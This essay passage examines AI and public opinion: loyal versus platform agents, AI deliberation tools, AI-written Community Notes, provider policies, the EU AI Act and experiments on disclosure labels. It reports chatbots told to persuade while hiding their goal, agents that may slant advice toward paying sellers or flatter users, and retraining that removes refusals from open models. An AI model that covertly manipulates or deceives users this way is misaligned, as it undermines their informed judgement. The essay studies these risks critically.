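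Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, propose agents that owe loyalty to the user. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as buying a ticket, as well as answering questions. A "platform agent" works like a matchmaker who deals with both sides and takes a cut, while an "agent advocate" represents only the user, as a lawyer represents a client. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to be the default, because the big platforms already have the users and data and need to recover billions in AI investment. They also expect people who delegate their browsing to lose the habit of looking around for themselves, so the agent would control both what they see and how it is presented.

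Two products launched in autumn 2026 test this. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, announced Muse on 8 September. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that people can message like another person and that can send emails or book travel. OpenAI's equivalent is called Dots. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that they were available worldwide on its $20-a-month plan and promised that they "find ways to help before you ask".

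That promise changes the assistant channel, because an agent that offers suggestions unprompted chooses some of the subjects instead of leaving them all to the user. It also doesn't have to compete for attention as a campaign's text does, because its user has already given it access. If the agent reads the café owner's messages for her, a campaign may have to get past it to reach her.

Muse contains no advertising, and Meta promises to keep conversations away from its advertising systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, calls this promise "a policy rather than a property of the system", because Meta could still see what happens in a user's workspace. Meta plans a confidential version in which it can't. That would protect users' privacy, but it wouldn't guarantee that Muse acts in their interests, because if Meta had trained the model to favour certain sellers,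 it would still favour them.

Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the newsletter Sources that the fee would be "a very small cut". He expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026).

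Suppose the fee were 2%, and the café owner asked Muse whether to replace her coffee machine. A new £3,000 machine would earn Meta £60, while advice to mend the old one might earn it nothing. This gives Meta a motive to slant the advice, though it isn't evidence that Muse's advice is slanted. The fee gives Meta no obvious reason to care what she thinks about a road charge. But a company that already earns money from an agent's recommendations could later sell influence over what users think about other subjects.

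Subscriptions pay for Dots, so its provider depends less on sellers. But the provider still benefits from keeping subscribers happy, and people prefer assistants that agree with them. Even an agent that serves only the café owner could therefore tell her what she wants to hear. To protect her judgement, it also needs to tell her when her reasoning is weak, as a good lawyer tells a client when the case is weak.

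Kapoor and colleagues recommend public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, open standards that let different agents work together, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting out rival agents. They also suggest credentials that certify an agent's duty to its user. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an AI's loyalty, and that a start-up that begins with loyal agents may find disloyal ones more profitable. People may also prefer the platforms' agents because they are convenient. Meta's Muse is free to start using, which an independent rival without Meta's other income would struggle to match.

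### Machines that look for agreement

A personal agent, however loyal, helps one person at a time. AI can also help a group work out what it thinks. The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Google DeepMind researchers led by Michael Henry Tessler described in *Science* in 2024. It works like this:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
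2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes.
4. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Like the reward model that made chatbots more persuasive, the method scores drafts, but it scores them by how much the group would endorse them rather than how far they would shift someone's views. Whoever runs the machine chooses the scoring criterion and the question the group answers.

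Governments have since used AI mostly to summarise what large numbers of people write. Sarabi (2025), in *How AI Can Unlock Public Wisdom and Revitalize Democratic Governance*, reports that Bowling Green, Kentucky, gathered the views of nearly 8,000 people about the city's next 25 years. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to help analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. The results informed a citizens' assembly that agreed on 22 recommendations. California used AI to analyse over 1,000 responses after the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires.

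These cases show that AI makes it practical to read far more of what people write. They don't show that the summaries were fair or changed the decisions. Sarabi also helps design California's programme, so isn't an independent judge of it. Sarabi warns of "participation-washing", in which a government collects impressive public input and ignores it. A council that had already decided on a road charge could ignore even the best summary.

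Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object even to tools that work well. They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, not just as a way to reach good decisions, and that automating those parts destroys their value. Where people disagree deeply and have unequal power, they also need a fair and transparent procedure that the losers can accept. In one project they review, a model wrote statements for participants and predicted which ones they would support. 84% of participants thought their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", but predicting accurately how people would vote is not the same as letting them vote.

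An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that deliberation tools treat politics as a conversation between individuals with nothing at stake. In practice, people form their views in parties, churches and movements, and learn to compromise because they will have to deal with the same opponents again. One of its examples is the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors, patients and donor families argued about it for a decade and reached a result that most could accept, though few got everything they wanted. A machine might have drafted a similar compromise in an afternoon, but it would not have built the relationships that made people willing to live with it.

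The objection is strongest when AI replaces something people already do. If the council cancels its public meeting and has a model summarise written comments, the café owner's comment may become "some businesses raised concerns", and she never hears from the people who ride the buses. The objection is weaker when nobody would otherwise read the comments. Similarly, Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal decisions but use them to help people find information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

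### AI-written Community Notes

X's Community Notes are closer to that informal role. They act on curation, by adding context to misleading posts. Users write and rate the notes, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The algorithm that X's researchers described in 2022 fits a formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

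The last term accounts for the support a note gets because it suits one side. The remainder is the note's own helpfulness, which has to pass a threshold. Suppose 800 left-leaning and 200 right-leaning users rate two notes. If 90% of the left and 10% of the right like the first note, it has 74% support overall. If 70% of each group like the second, it has 70%. The first note would win a simple vote, but the formula scores the second higher.

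In July 2025, X began letting AI systems write Community Notes, but people still decide which ones are published. This favours people's own judgement more than an AI verdict would, because readers with opposing politics have to find a note persuasive before it is published. But AI can write notes much faster than people can rate them, so raters' attention limits how many can be assessed. Writers could also train a model to produce notes that sound balanced, whether or not they are right. A true note that embarrasses one party may never be published, and X can at any time change the formula that selects notes from the ratings.

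### What providers forbid

Providers can limit targeted persuasion more directly. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, but a written policy doesn't make a model refuse. In a July 2026 study reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to argue for policies on behalf of a campaign and to hide its goal. It shifted British participants' views by about 13 points. A model can't reliably distinguish such research from a real campaign, so a ban depends on the provider noticing who its customers are and what they are doing.

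A ban also applies to the residents' group as much as to the car-park company. If the provider makes exceptions, or classes a charity's appeal as political and a company's as marketing, it decides who may use the cheapest source of skilled persuasion.

Two leading developers have treated persuasion differently in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company tests for before release. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The April 2025 revision dropped it, leaving the risk to OpenAI's usage policies, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. That threshold is aimed at catastrophes, so a model that swayed a town's vote or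 slightly slanted millions of answers probably wouldn't reach it.

Testing for manipulation is also harder than testing for persuasion. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* found that models that used manipulative techniques more often weren't consistently better at changing people's minds. A provider that measured only the techniques could miss a model that manipulates rarely but effectively, and measuring only the change in opinion would penalise honest arguments.

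None of these rules binds a modified open model. When a campaign runs one on its own computers, the developer can't see or refuse the campaign's requests. The model may have learned to refuse some requests, but Ball and Hackemann note that further training can remove what post-training added. A licence may still forbid political use, but to enforce it the developer has to discover the breach and sue. Restrictions on commercial models could push the least scrupulous persuaders towards open ones, while honest campaigns stay under the stricter rules.

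Open models also make loyal agents possible, because users can check and control a model they run themselves. Kapoor and colleagues consider open models essential for that reason. Banning them would remove one of the few alternatives to the big providers' assistants.

### What the law covers

Unlike a provider's policy, the law can reach the people who use open models, if the authorities can identify them. The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act has banned some forms of AI manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 5 prohibits an AI system if it:

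- uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The ban applies only if all three conditions hold. A chatbot that hid the recovery in shop takings and rushed the café owner into a pledge might well meet the first two. But a regulator would struggle to show that one changed vote on a road charge was a significant harm, even if thousands of such votes decided the result. The ban covers every channel, including assistants and feeds, but seems likely to catch only extreme cases.

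An EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Each advertisement must include a label, the sponsor's name and, if the sponsor used personal data to target people, an explanation of how. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. That reduces paid persuasion, but also makes it harder for new groups without an audience to reach people through advertising. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots.

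Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI. A narrower California law, in effect since 2019, forbids using a bot to influence a vote or a sale while misleading people into thinking it is human. Both laws rest on the idea that people will be more careful if they know they are talking to a machine.

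### Labels that do little, and one that does more

The evidence suggests that labelling messages as AI-written doesn't make them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, though nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when told that an AI had written them. The two findings may not conflict, because people can rate a message as unpersuasive and still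 be moved by it.

In the week before Article 50 took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested its approach by having 1,500 British adults talk live with the same chatbot, varying only the notice on the screen.

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Prominent label that this is AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

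The AI label gave people no new information, because 98–99% of participants in every group knew they had talked with an AI. The fuller notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, and halved the chatbot's persuasive effect. People who saw it argued back more and talked slightly longer, which looks more like weighing reasons than refusing to listen. They also thought worse of the campaign. Campaigns therefore have a strong reason to avoid such a notice unless the law requires it.

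A general warning may work nearly as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI systems "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present information selectively. The warning cut the chatbot's effect on their political views by about half, without significantly reducing their trust in AI. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference. If that holds up, a school or a newspaper could give people some protection without any campaign's cooperation.

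DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning had almost no effect, but it was about bias rather than an intention to persuade. Their chatbot was also correcting economic misconceptions, whereas Orchinik and Rand's argued about contested political questions. Neither experiment tested whether the same warning affects true and false claims differently. A warning that weakened both equally would protect people from a dishonest campaign but also make their mistakes harder to correct. Its effect might also fade with repetition, as may happen with the fuller notice.

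Disclosing a motive doesn't always work. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels did little to protect people choosing books, perhaps because they had no opinion to defend and little to lose. Every disclosure law also depends on deployers being honest. A campaign can describe a persuasive chatbot as an information service, and a foreign government secretly running an open model will disclose nothing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want authorities to be able to audit what deployers report.

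### When the state defines neutrality

A law requiring neutral answers, meant to stop providers from slanting everyday assistants, would give control of the answers to whoever defines neutrality. Governments have an interest in what the public believes. One that had introduced the road charge could call any summary that began with the shops' losses biased, and every provider would have to change its answer at once. When one company slants its assistant, people can compare it with a rival's, but a single official standard would remove that check.

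Ball and Hackemann would rather have many competing models, audits that let outsiders verify how developers have shaped the models, and better public education. The law could support this by regulating disclosure instead of content. It could require providers to publish the instructions they give their assistants, announce changes, disclose payments and let independent researchers run tests. xAI had published Grok's system prompts, which helped the *New York Times* measure how Grok's politics had changed.

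Published instructions don't show what a model learned in training, so researchers would still have to test its answers in several languages and with different kinds of users. Even then, a government could defeat these safeguards if it chose the auditors or could punish a provider for results it disliked.
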